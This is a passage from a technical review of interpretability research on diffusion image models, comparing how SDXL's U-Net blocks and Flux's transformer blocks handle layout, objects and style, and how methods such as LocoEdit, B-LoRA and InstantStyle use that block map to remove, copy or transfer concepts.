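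In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) combined reading with editing in Stable Diffusion 1.4 at several points during denoising. They worked with pictures the model was generating, so they could also look for information about a picture before it was visible.

### Layout in the first denoising step

Tinaz and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the updates of three transformer blocks: the last in the down path at 16×16, the one in the middle block at 8×8, and the first in the up path at 16×16. They used 50 denoising steps and trained a separate autoencoder for each block at the first, middle and last steps.

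The researchers labelled the features automatically. They used other models to name and outline the objects in the finished pictures for 40,000 prompts, then gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with that object's outline. To predict the layout of a new picture, they looked up the most active features at each position and compared those features' labels with the nouns in the prompt.

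The predictions were scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and actual outlines divided by the total area they cover. At the first denoising step, predictions from the middle block's features had an average IoU of about 0.26. For two outlines of equal size, this means about 41 per cent of each lies inside the other. At that step, the model's own estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable.

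An IoU of 0.26 is a rough prediction, and some of the overlap would probably occur by chance, since objects tend to be near the centre of a picture. With the DDIM sampler used here, the initial noise and the prompt already determine the whole picture, so it is less surprising that the layout is predictable so early. The notable result is that part of the picture can be read in a fairly simple form after one partial pass through the network.

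Predictions improved until about the middle of denoising and then levelled off. The features also became more specific. At the last step, for example, the predicted outline of a church left out its doors and windows, probably because more specific features covered them.

Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout from all three blocks. Predictions were most accurate from the up-path block and least accurate from the middle block, a result the researchers attribute to the middle block's lower resolution. An 8×8 grid can't trace an outline precisely even if the block represents the right objects in the right places, so the lower score is weak evidence that the middle block contains less information about composition. The researchers saw no strong specialisation among the three blocks in this respect.

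### Editing early, midway and late

For the edits, Tinaz and colleagues changed only the middle block's update. They divided denoising into an early stage (the first 40 per cent), a middle stage (the next 40 per cent) and a final stage (the last 20 per cent).

One set of edits tried to move an object into a chosen quarter of the picture. They added the object's features inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere:

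ΔD′_ij = ΔD_ij + β · Σ f_c  inside the chosen quarter

ΔD′_ij = ΔD_ij − Σ f_c  elsewhere

ΔD_ij is the block's update at one position, the sum covers every feature labelled with the object's name, and β sets the strength. The test used ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog. A separate model then located the object in the finished picture.

Another set of edits added one feature everywhere to give the picture the look of a cartoon, a painting or a beach. For 1,000 prompts, the researchers counted an edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the intended concept by any amount:

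| Stage edited | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits clearly controlled the object's location, while final-stage edits had no effect on it. By chance, the object would land in the correct quarter of the picture 25 per cent of the time. Style edits worked best in the middle stage, where they mostly preserved the composition. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and late ones changed only fine texture. The success rates for style overstate how well the early and late edits worked, because random changes would raise the similarity score about half the time.

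In the final stage of denoising, the layout was about as readable as it ever became, but changing the features that revealed it did not move the objects. By then the noisy latent already contains the objects, so the block's activation can reflect their positions without determining them.

The location edits used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, which complicates the comparison between stages. Tinaz and colleagues needed a very strong edit early on, probably because the skip connections and the run without a prompt bypass the edited update. The weaker edits in the middle stage already distorted the picture without moving the object, so more strength might not have helped. The 80 per cent figure shows that a very strong edit at the middle block can set the layout, but it doesn't show that the block normally does so.

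Tinaz and colleagues changed style by editing the middle block of an older model, whereas most experiments on SDXL locate style in up.0.1. They edited only that block, so the same edits might have worked as well or better elsewhere.

### One dictionary for four blocks

Separate autoencoders make it hard to follow a concept through the network, because feature 100 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 100 in another. In SharedSAE, Lei and Yao trained a single dictionary for down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1 in SDXL across all 50 denoising steps.

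The updates of different blocks vary in size and character, and they change over time. SharedSAE therefore divides each update by the block's typical size to give x, then computes

u = E(A_b(x) − β_x) + β_z + φ_t(t) + φ_{b,t}(b, t)

E is the shared encoder, and A_b is a small correction for block b. The two β terms are learned offsets. φ_t adjusts for the time step, and φ_{b,t} adds a small adjustment for each combination of block and time step. The 20 largest positive entries of u become the coefficients, and the same 10,240 features reconstruct the update in every block.

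The shared dictionary left an average of 0.400 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.492 for four separate autoencoders. But Lei and Yao ran those four in the original one-step setting of the SDXL Turbo study they came from, so the difference doesn't show that sharing a dictionary by itself improves reconstruction. With the shared dictionary, mid.0 had the most unexplained variance, at 0.455. Surkov and colleagues had also found mid.0's update the hardest to reconstruct.

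One feature that Lei and Yao located in mid.0 was among the most relevant for cats, dogs and horses. It was active on the animal's body whatever the species or pose, and its average activity for other concepts was at least ten times lower. This is an example of a fairly abstract feature in the middle block, though the other three blocks can use the same dictionary entry.

Lei and Yao measured each block's share of the activity related to a concept. Early in denoising, down.2.1 had the largest share. Its share generally fell over time, while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 rose. For most concepts, down.2.1 still remained the largest contributor. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, leading features of down.2.1 were active early and then faded, and leading features of up.0.1 became active later.

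A block's share of the activity can rise without its own activity rising. If the activity is 6 in down.2.1, 2 in mid.0 and 2 in the other blocks together, mid.0 has 20 per cent of the total. If down.2.1 then falls to 3 and nothing else changes, mid.0 has 29 per cent. Lei and Yao found that activity in down.2.1 falls in absolute terms, so at least some of the apparent movement towards mid.0 may be due to that fall.

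The training method may also make the blocks look more alike than they are. One term in the loss pulls the average coefficients of the other three blocks towards those of mid.0, so a feature may appear in several blocks partly because of this term. The measure records activity, so it doesn't show how much any block changed the picture.

### When each block takes effect

Surkov and colleagues provide some causal evidence for a similar order. They inserted features from their autoencoders into SDXL during only part of a 25-step denoising process, such as from step 5 to 10. Features of up.0.1 began to take effect later than those of down.2.1. Starting any edit later preserved more of the original picture. The evidence consists of example pictures, but it comes from changing the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on how SharedSAE measures activity.

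Surkov and colleagues found that the active features in SDXL changed little from one step to the next after a short initial period. Lei and Yao compared the five leading features for a concept in down.2.1 with those at the start of denoising, and found that the overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 as denoising continued. These findings can both be true, because small changes between neighbouring steps can add up over the whole process.

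A map of the blocks therefore has to specify when each entry applies. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, strong edits to the middle block can control layout early in denoising, but the edits tried from the middle stage of denoising onwards did not. The evidence that up.0.1 controls style comes largely from prompt swaps that lasted for the whole process, and a few steps may have produced most of the effect. The map should also give noise levels, since step 10 has a different noise level in a 25-step process than in a 50-step one. It should list separately what an observer can read at a given point and what an edit can change there.

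One experiment could show much of what SDXL's blocks affect at each stage of denoising. It would divide denoising into five periods and edit four blocks, one at a time, in each period, giving 20 combinations. Each edit would need to be the same size relative to the block's usual update, and people would judge changes in layout and style separately. If every block affected layout early and style later, the timing of the edit would matter more than the choice of block. If down.2.1 mainly affected layout and up.0.1 mainly affected style in every period, the existing block labels would hold throughout denoising.

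## What image models without a bottleneck show

In SDXL, up.0.0 is the last block that strongly influences the object, and it runs just before up.0.1, the block that most influences colour. The U-Net's narrowing and widening could explain this order, but any deep network might determine the object before its colour. Diffusion transformers help distinguish these explanations because they keep one resolution throughout and have no middle block.

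A diffusion transformer cuts the noisy latent into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A stack of similar blocks then updates the tokens without changing their number. Flux, a widely used example, has 57 blocks. For a 512×512-pixel picture, it uses 1,024 image tokens, each covering 16×16 pixels (*MotifFlow*, 2026). In SDXL, every cross-attention layer receives the same encoded prompt. In Flux, the text tokens pass through the network alongside the image tokens, so both change from block to block, and every token can attend to every other (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, *ConceptAttention*, 2025). The first 19 blocks ("double-stream") keep separate weights and separate states for text and image, while the other 38 ("single-stream") join both into one sequence.

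### Swapping prompts in Flux

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the prompt swap to this design in *SplitFlux*. They ran Flux once with prompt A and once with prompt B, saved the text state at each block, and fed these states into a third run. In that run, the chosen blocks received the states from prompt B and the rest received those from prompt A.

One set of prompts varied the object in "a photo of a [object]", and the other varied only the colour in "a photo of a [colour] object", so "style" here means colour. Each set had ten groups of prompts and used ten random seeds per group, giving 100 pictures. Grounding DINO, an object detector, checked whether B's object appeared. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, judged the style.

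| Blocks given prompt B | Pictures with B's object | Pictures with B's colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

The division is much sharper than any found in SDXL, partly because of the scoring. With yes-or-no scoring, a picture that moves only slightly towards prompt B scores zero, whereas an average CLIP score would reflect the change. The ranges of blocks are wide, so the results don't show whether every block in a range matters.

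A LoRA experiment in the same study suggests a more gradual boundary. When Yang and colleagues loaded only the weights trained in the content blocks, the object often lost its identity or structure. Adding the weights from blocks 30, 31 and 32 in turn preserved more of the object but also brought in more of the style. Leaving blocks 30 and 31 untrained lowered a content-similarity score from 0.784 to 0.709. Blocks 20–29 can therefore determine which object appears, but later blocks help reproduce a particular one.

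The swap may also transfer image information along with the text. *Images Talk Back* (2026) describes how image tokens in such models write information into the text tokens, and how later blocks read it back. By block 20, B's text state has passed through 19 blocks alongside B's image tokens. If the run with prompt B generates its own picture, its text state may contain information about that picture, as a restored activation does in causal tracing. The 100 per cent for blocks 20–29 may partly result from this image information.

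### The first 19 blocks and layer 18

Blocks 1–19 may still matter despite their zeros. From block 20 onwards the third run receives A's text again, so prompt B can act only through the information the image tokens have already taken from it. According to *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, the double-stream blocks mainly prepare the text, and the single-stream blocks then pass its meaning to the image tokens, so little of prompt B would have reached the image by block 20.

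Removing blocks gives a very different impression. In Flux-schnell, a distilled version of Flux that needs only a few steps, Surkov and colleagues found that layer 18 had larger activations than other layers, and that removing it, patching its activations or steering them had a large effect. They give no figures, but Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the undistilled Flux.1-dev in *Stable Flow*. They bypassed each layer in turn for 64 prompts and compared the results with the original pictures. Layer 18 had the fourth-largest effect on all four similarity measures, after layers 0, 1 and 2. Bypassing it changed the picture's overall structure and the subject's identity, while bypassing the last layer, 56, changed texture and fine detail.

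Even so, layer 18 falls outside SplitFlux's content range. Avrahami and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 18 is SplitFlux's block 19, the last double-stream block. Surkov and colleagues don't specify where their count starts, but they trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's separate image stream, which points to a double-stream block. Their layer 18 is therefore SplitFlux's block 18 or 19, and swapping the prompt in all of blocks 1–19 had no effect.

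The two results are compatible, because a prompt swap does not detect processing that is the same for both prompts. In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that quality dropped sharply when they removed Flux's 18th block, and they suggest that the boundary between the two block types may be responsible. A block that prepares text and image for joint processing could be essential to every picture without determining what the picture shows. Layer 0 is an extreme case, since bypassing it leaves only noise.

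Surkov and colleagues also edited pictures with features learned at layer 18, but they added each feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. The edits therefore show that the features are useful, but not that layer 18 is the best place to apply them.

### Measuring what each block takes from the text

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for concepts by measuring how much each text token adds to the image tokens. For image token i and text token j, the attention contribution in one block is

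cont(i, j) = ‖ Σ_h a_ij^h · v_j^h · W_O^h ‖

Here a_ij^h is the attention weight in head h, v_j^h is the text token's value vector, and W_O^h is the matrix that converts the head's output into an update. The sum runs over all heads. This measure depends on the size of the vector a token supplies as well as its attention weight. For example, with a single head, a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3.

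For each concept, Zarei and colleagues ranked the blocks by the average contribution of the words that name it. They then gave the K highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman", to see whether the concept disappeared. They judged the results with a model that answers questions about pictures, a measure of style similarity, and CLIP. The concepts were artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content.

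The results varied with the model. Concepts were concentrated in a few of the ten blocks in SANA but more spread out across the 28 blocks of PixArt-α. They also varied with the kind of concept:

- **Characters and animals in Flux.** A neutral prompt in just two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Celebrities and landmarks also faded much more readily than animals, which seem to depend on text entering at many blocks.
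- **Artists in PixArt-α.** Four blocks were enough to remove the style of about 80 per cent of artists. Picasso typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh about 12.

Zarei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the artists whose styles needed few blocks with those whose styles needed many. It described the first group's styles as more abstract and the second group's as more detailed. This is only suggestive, because nobody rated the styles without knowing which group each belonged to.

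When many blocks supply the same concept, inserting a new concept can take fewer blocks than removing the old one. The result for animals can therefore be consistent with SplitFlux, where ten blocks were enough to replace an object.

In PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a search through every window of six adjacent blocks. The best window reduced style similarity by 0.081, and the six highest-ranked blocks reduced it by 0.070. The ranking was about 28 times faster but did slightly worse, even though it could choose non-adjacent blocks. This is possibly because the measure uses absolute lengths, so a block with large activations may rank highly without having an equally large effect on the picture.

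The editing tests used only PixArt-α. To teach the model a new subject from a few photographs, the researchers trained nine of its 28 blocks. The resulting images matched prompts better than those from training the whole model, and there was less damage to related concepts, such as other breeds of dog. To remove an artist's style, they trained five blocks. This removed the style about as completely as full training, which took at least 15–20 per cent longer and needed substantially more memory. Neither test compared these blocks with a different set of the same size, so part of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights.

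### Whether content always comes first

Li and colleagues ran a broader test of order on Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen Image, replacing the text state with zeros in one block at a time. This generally did more harm in early blocks than in late ones, so they conclude that the models determine the main content first and the detail later.

But colour, shape and spatial relations followed similar curves across the blocks, which is unexpected given SplitFlux. Li and colleagues also multiplied the text state by 1.5 in five Flux blocks, all before block 30. This raised a benchmark score for colour from 0.732 to 0.780, while doing the same in five random blocks gave 0.762. The change may persist in the text state and affect later blocks too. The benchmark also tests whether the model matches colour words to the right objects, as well as whether it applies the colours. The result therefore doesn't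 refute SplitFlux, but it is evidence against treating blocks 30–57 as the only ones that matter for colour.

Results from other models are mixed. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies about 270 attention heads that most influence an object's identity in a 60-block model. Of these, 89 are in the first ten blocks and 85 are in the last ten. Swapping only the early heads changed the object, which supports the idea that early blocks determine its identity. But the late heads don't fit a simple division in which early blocks handle content and later blocks handle style. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) reports that the blocks associated with particular attributes differ between Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

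The content that can be read from the image tokens may even follow the opposite order. In *DifFRACT* (2026), sparse features represented edges and patches of colour at layer 6, object parts at layer 12 and composition at layer 18. This makes sense if the network has to identify what the noisy patches show before it can compute how to change them. *Structured Residual Connectivity Matters for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar progression, from detail to meaning and back to detail, and divides the blocks into an encoder half and a decoder half. A transformer may therefore learn something like the U-Net's sequence of processing without changing resolution.

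### Bottleneck or order of processing

Flux shows that a network can determine the object and the colour in different blocks without ever narrowing. The prompt swaps in SDXL had already pointed this way. The two models' locations can be compared as a share of total depth, counting cross-attention layers in SDXL and blocks in Flux:

| Model | Strong influence on the object | Strong influence on colour |
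|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20–34% and 49–63% | 63–77% |
| Flux | 33–51% | 51–100% |

In both models the object comes before the colour, but at different depths. The change of block type in Flux could explain why its content range starts at block 20. It can't explain the boundary between blocks 29 and 30, which are both single-stream, so the order of the blocks is a more plausible explanation there.

Flux and SDXL also differ in their training data, text encoders and training objective. Flux takes its text tokens from T5, a language model, whereas SDXL uses only CLIP encoders. Flux learns a straight path between picture and noise, z_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, instead of SDXL's curved one. Despite these differences, Flux is enough to show that the division can exist without a bottleneck. But the differences make it harder to conclude that order explains the division in SDXL, since two models may have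 similar arrangements for different reasons.

PixArt-α would allow a closer comparison. Like SDXL, it learns to predict noise and receives a fixed encoded prompt through cross-attention, but all its blocks work at one resolution. A test could change the object or colour in the prompt given to a few consecutive blocks at a time, moving through all 28. This would show whether the blocks that set content still come first in a model without Flux's changing text representations and two block types. Training a U-Net and a transformer on the same pictures, with the same text encoder and objective, would remove the remaining differences.

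## Using the block map to edit, copy or remove a concept

Many of the researchers who located concepts in SDXL wanted to edit pictures. If up.0.1 controls style, an editor should be able to change the style through that block alone and do less damage than by changing the whole network. Researchers have tried to use the map by rewriting weights to remove a concept, training weights to copy one from a picture, and feeding a reference picture into selected blocks.

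The edits often work, but most of the comparisons are between whole methods, so it is harder to tell how much of the success comes from choosing the right blocks.

### Rewriting a few layers to remove a concept

Swapping prompts removes Van Gogh's style only if someone supplies the second prompt every time. LocoEdit, which Basu and colleagues developed to follow their LocoGen search, makes the change permanent. It edits the key and value matrices of the layers LocoGen located, so that a prompt naming Van Gogh produces roughly the keys and values those layers computed for "a painting" before the edit.

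The method starts from N prompts that name the concept and N counterparts that leave it out. From each prompt it takes one vector, the encoded last token of the subject. Let X hold the vectors from the original prompts, one per row, and X* those from the counterparts. Let Ŵ be a layer's old key matrix, written so that the text vectors multiply it from the left. The desired keys are then Y = X*Ŵ, and the new matrix W should minimise

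J(W) = ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W − Ŵ‖²

The first term asks the new matrix to treat the original text like the replacement. The second keeps it close to the old one. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

2Xᵀ(XW − Y) + 2λ(W − Ŵ) = 0

(XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀY + λŴ

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(XᵀY + λŴ)

The inverse exists for any positive λ, so the edit needs one calculation per matrix and no training. The solution for the value matrix has the same form, with its own Ŵ. Basu and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for both matrices.

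The case of a single pair of prompts shows what the edit does to other text. If x and x* are the two vectors, an unrelated text vector z now produces the key

zW = zŴ + [z·x / (‖x‖² + λ)] · (x* − x)Ŵ

If x has length 1, the concept itself (z = x) receives 99 per cent of the intended change. A word whose vector has a dot product of 0.3 with x receives about 30 per cent of it, and a word with a perpendicular vector is unaffected. Side effects therefore depend on how similar the text encoder makes two concepts. Editing fewer layers limits where these side effects occur, but doesn't reduce them within the edited layers.

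### How well the removal works

LocoEdit imitates the prompt swap, so the strength of the swap gives some idea of what to expect. In Basu and colleagues' user study, evaluators rated the effect of each swap from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete removal or replacement). The 92.58 per cent agreement with LocoGen counts every rating above 1. Higher ratings were much less common, especially for style:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or more | Rated 4 or more | Rated 5 |
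|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.28% | 37.50% | 13.89% |
| Objects | 92.22% | 62.22% | 39.44% |
| Facts | 100% | 86.67% | 59.17% |

These figures combine results from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, SDXL and OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. The located layers usually affect a style, but swapping them rarely removes the style completely.

After the weight edits, CLIP scores moved in the intended direction for all four models. Style edits lowered the score most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Factual updates worked about equally well in all four. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit roughly matched earlier removal methods for style and did slightly worse for objects. Basu and colleagues attribute the weaker object score to LocoEdit changing only an object's trademarked features.

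To check for damage, they tested LocoEdit on 320 ordinary prompts, combining 80 objects with four settings. The average CLIP score was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after a style edit and 29.40 after an object edit. Their earlier method, which edits the text encoder, scored 29.61 and 29.32 after the same two kinds of edit. LocoEdit did little harm to everyday subjects. But the formula predicts the most damage to concepts whose text vectors are similar to the edited concept's, such as Monet after an edit to Van Gogh, and prompts about everyday objects are a weak test of that.

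Basu and colleagues also compared LocoEdit with editing every cross-attention layer. In their examples, editing every layer gave wrong pictures for some objects and facts, while editing only the located layers gave correct ones. This evidence consists only of example pictures. It also compares the located layers only with the full set, so it can't show whether they are better than another small set.

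Another experiment removed styles by switching off individual neurons instead of replacing the matrices. In the located layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers chose the key and value neurons whose activations differed most between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons weakened the style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also lowered picture quality, probably because the same neurons carry other information.

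Finding a location doesn't guarantee a successful edit. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found effective layers for individual prompts, but LocoEdit produced meaningless pictures when applied to those layers. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder. CLIP reads text in one direction, so the last token of the subject can summarise the words before it. DeepFloyd's encoder, T5, lets every token attend to every other, which spreads the information across the prompt. LocoGen's prompt swap replaces all the text vectors, whereas LocoEdit fits its change to just one of them.

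### Copying content and style from one picture

B-LoRA uses the map to learn from a picture instead of removing something. Frenkel and colleagues train LoRA weights only in up.0.0, for content, and up.0.1, for style. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze SDXL and its text encoders, and add LoRA weights of rank 64 to the attention layers of the two blocks.
2. Train these weights for 1,000 steps to reconstruct one picture from the prompt "A [v]". This takes about ten minutes on an A100 graphics card.
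3. Repeat the training separately for a second picture.
4. Load the up.0.0 weights from the content picture and the up.0.1 weights from the style picture, then generate with "A [c] in [s] style".

Nothing in the training loss makes one block learn the object and the other the style, and the prompt names neither. Any separation therefore has to come from the blocks' existing tendencies. In Frenkel and colleagues' examples, adding the object's class to the training prompt made later recombination worse. An editor can also load only one set of weights and describe the rest in words, for example to turn a photographed toy into gold. Leaving out the other nine blocks reduces storage by 70 per cent.

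Frenkel and colleagues tested the method on 50 pairs drawn from 23 objects and 25 style pictures. They measured similarity with DINO, an image network trained without labels, by comparing each result with the content picture and with the style picture:

| Method | Similarity to the style picture | Similarity to the content picture |
|---|---|---|
| B-LoRA | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| DreamBooth-LoRA with ControlNet | 0.863 | 0.769 |
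| StyleAligned | 0.829 | 0.792 |
| StyleDrop | 0.790 | 0.874 |
| ZipLoRA | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| SWAG (not based on SDXL) | 0.883 | 0.788 |

The StyleAligned, StyleDrop and ZipLoRA scores are for versions trained, like B-LoRA, on a single content picture. A high content score isn't always good, because a method can get one by copying the content picture along with its original style. Frenkel and colleagues think this explains ZipLoRA's 0.933. SWAG, an older kind of style-transfer method, scored almost the same as B-LoRA, so these scores can't show that using SDXL's block structure gives better results.

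People showed a clearer preference. In 1,020 answers, the 34 participants preferred B-LoRA to StyleAligned 94 per cent of the time, to ZipLoRA 91 per cent and to StyleDrop 88 per cent. But these methods differ in much more than the blocks they use.

Frenkel and colleagues chose up.0.0 with up.0.1 by comparing pairs of blocks, and this comparison is more relevant. It covered the six inner blocks, including the middle block, and the 64×64 blocks on either side. The chosen blocks were therefore compared with their neighbours, but Frenkel and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye, using only two grids of examples.

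### Feeding a reference picture into selected blocks

InstantStyle copies a style without any training on the reference picture. Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024), in *InstantStyle*, start from IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a diffusion model take a picture as a prompt. CLIP encodes the reference picture, and the adapter gives each cross-attention layer a second set of keys and values, K′ and V′, computed from that encoding:

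output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V + s · softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) · V′

The strength s controls how strongly the reference picture influences the result, relative to the text. If s is high in every layer, objects from the reference leak into the result, but if it is low, the style is faint. Users of the original adapter therefore had to adjust s for each picture.

Wang and colleagues tried different attention blocks, and two stood out. The reference picture's features affected colour, material and atmosphere through up.0.1, and spatial layout through down.2.1. InstantStyle sets s to 1 in up.0.1 and to 0 everywhere else. In the examples, this preserved the style and removed leaks that careful tuning of the original adapter did not, such as flowers from the reference appearing on a dog's tail.

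The researchers also trained a new adapter on 4 million captioned pictures, using only the style blocks. Its results were similar to those from the original adapter with the other blocks switched off, so the finding is less likely to depend on how functions happened to be divided among the original adapter's blocks.

Adding down.2.1, the layout block, helps when the user considers layout part of the style. With a round paper cut as the reference, only the version with both blocks kept the round composition. With other references, adding down.2.1 brought back unwanted content.

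InstantStyle gives partly independent support for the map, because it inserts pictures instead of text. However, Wang and colleagues cite B-LoRA's finding as an inspiration and report no scores for individual blocks.

They also tried an edit that doesn't depend on location, subtracting the CLIP encoding of a phrase such as "balloons, white cat" from that of the reference picture. This reduced leakage too, but they still had to adjust the strength by hand.

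### When colour is part of the content

B-LoRA's division works poorly when an object's colour is part of its identity. Block up.0.1 learns colour along with style, so replacing its weights can make a toy or pet look like a different one. Frenkel and colleagues suggest keeping the content picture's own up.0.1 weights at 40 to 50 per cent strength while a text prompt changes the style. This preserves the original colours but also brings back part of the old style.

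The method can also learn objects from the style picture's background as part of the style, and scenes with many elements can lose their structure.

*Abstract-LoRA* (Hu, 2026) addresses complex backgrounds by training a third block. To choose it, Hu swapped prompts that differed only in the subject ("a woman" or "a man") or only in the background ("plain" or "complex"). One block mainly affected the background, and B-LoRA's content block mainly affected the subject. Hu labels the background block B1 but doesn't give its position in SDXL, so this result can't be added to the map.

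Using the background block preserved more of the content but weakened the style's colours. Doubling the strength of the style weights distorted the content, so Hu made a simplified picture from the style image, consisting of a few rectangles in its main colours. A second set of up.0.1 weights, trained on this picture and added at half strength, restored much of the colour. The table gives averages over 80 pairs of pictures with complex backgrounds:

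| Method | Content similarity (DINOv2) | Style similarity (VGG) |
|---|---|---|
| B-LoRA | 0.454 | 0.923 |
| With the background block | 0.574 | 0.861 |
| With the background block and colour picture | 0.557 | 0.908 |

The full method gained much more in content similarity than it lost in style similarity. But the background block also added trainable weights, and Hu didn't report results for a different third block, so the gain may come partly from the extra weights.

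### Styles that need more than one block

*UnZipLoRA* tackles the harder task of separating the subject and style of the same picture so that each can be used alone. The researchers found B-LoRA's division too coarse for this because it could not recover the subject's unstylised appearance. They train a subject LoRA and a style LoRA together, and each can normally change only 30 per cent of the columns in a weight matrix. In certain up-path blocks reserved for subject or style, the corresponding LoRA can change every column.

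*UnZipLoRA* uses a second block for content and all the 64×64 blocks of the up path for style, according to its supplement. The supplement also places B-LoRA's style block in that 64×64 group, but Frenkel and colleagues place it at 32×32, in up.0.1. Their original paper is the better source for anyone copying B-LoRA's block assignments.

Participants preferred *UnZipLoRA* to B-LoRA in 63 per cent of comparisons for separating subject and style, and in 77 per cent for placing the two in new scenes. In another test, they preferred the version with reserved blocks to the one without them 86 per cent of the time for style, but only 55 per cent for the subject.

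The improvement in style is evidence that more than one block helps. It doesn't show that the researchers reserved the right blocks, because reserving a block also lifts the limit on how many of its columns can change. A fair control would lift the limit in the same number of randomly chosen blocks.

Embroidery poses a different problem for the map because its colours belong to the design, while its style lies in the stitches, yarn and sequins. In *One-shot Embroidery Customization via Contrastive LoRA Modulation*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) looked for the blocks that respond to this kind of style. For each embroidery photograph, they generated a flat drawing with the same design, ran both pictures through SDXL and compared each block's self-attention outputs.

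If the outputs were nearly identical, the block was mainly representing the shared design. The outputs of down.1.1, down.2.0, up.0.1 and up.0.2 differed most between the photograph and the drawing. The differences grew in the later denoising steps, as expected for fine texture. These four blocks include the usual style block and the block that controls written words, but not the middle block or its immediate neighbours.

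Ma and colleagues then trained LoRA weights in alternating steps. In one step, they trained every block to reproduce the drawing, and in the next, they trained only the four selected blocks to reproduce the embroidery. In a second stage, they used generated examples to separate the stitches further from the original design. To apply the style to a new design, they kept only the LoRA weights from the four blocks.

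In a study with 20 users, including two embroidery professionals, the final method beat all the alternatives. The table shows how often users preferred each alternative to it:

| Alternative | Overall quality | Match with the reference style | Preservation of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two blocks that differed most | 10.8% | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| All blocks | 9.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Four blocks without the second stage | 25.0% | 34.9% | 23.4% |
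| B-LoRA | 11.6% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| InstantStyle | 10.7% | 2.5% | 31.6% |

The number of blocks mattered, because using two captured too little of the stitching and using all of them mixed the style with the original colours and subject. But these votes don't compare the four chosen blocks with another four, so they give less evidence that the similarity measure picked the best ones.

### A different ranking of the layers

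Cohen, Nir and Shamir, in *Conditional Balance*, come closest to testing the choice itself. They ranked all 70 self-attention layers of SDXL, one at a time, instead of treating each transformer block as a unit. They generated pictures of one object in ten styles, with five pictures per style, and used an edge drawing to keep the shape constant. For each layer, they recorded the mean and spread of the queries and keys, and measured how far apart these statistics were for every pair of pictures. The score is

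G = average distance within a style / average distance between styles

A low G means the layer groups the pictures by style. Cohen and colleagues repeated the procedure with five objects and dropped each layer's best and worst scores before averaging.

The researchers first applied the ranking to StyleAligned, which makes the queries and keys of a new picture match the statistics of a reference picture. The original version does this in all 70 layers and often damages the content. Removing layers from the process at random improved the match with the prompt but weakened the style roughly in proportion. Keeping the highest-ranked layers instead gave a stronger style than random removal did at every number of layers, with no loss of content. About 30 layers usually gave the best balance.

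The chosen layers worked better than the same number of random layers. Most of the other studies lack this kind of control. The result also suggests that style is spread more widely than B-LoRA implies, since 30 layers must come from at least three blocks.

Cohen and colleagues then replaced B-LoRA's style layers with the ten layers they had ranked highest, keeping the number of layers the same. Participants preferred the new version in 195 of 252 votes, or 77 per cent. This suggests that the ten best layers for style are not all in up.0.1.

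The vote count overstates the strength of the evidence, because 42 people judged the same six examples. Some examples probably also used an edge or depth map to guide structure, and Cohen and colleagues limited the influence of such maps in their version. That change may explain part of the preference.

In their ablation, the up path seemed to handle these maps' fine details, while middle layers kept the overall structure aligned. As in the earlier ControlNet experiment, though, an add-on network supplied the structure.

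### Whether location predicts editing success

A location score should predict an edit's success best when it measures almost the same change that the edit makes. LocoEdit imitates LocoGen's prompt swap. If it did so perfectly for every token, the edited model would produce the same image as the prompt swap, so LocoGen's score would necessarily predict the result. LocoEdit fails on DeepFloyd because matching a single token imitates the swap poorly.

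The ranking in *Conditional Balance* uses the same query and key statistics that StyleAligned copies, so the ranking's success with StyleAligned is less surprising than its success with B-LoRA, which changes weights instead.

Prompt swaps are a weaker guide for choosing which blocks to train with LoRA. A swap tests whether a block can select something SDXL can already draw, but training also requires the block to store something new. A block that is good at one may be worse at the other, which may be why down.2.1 did well in Frenkel and colleagues' swaps but less well in training.

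Staniszewski and colleagues' work on written words is a better model for future comparisons because they also trained LoRA weights in other sets of three layers. But written words are an unusually favourable case, since a program can score them and so few layers control them.

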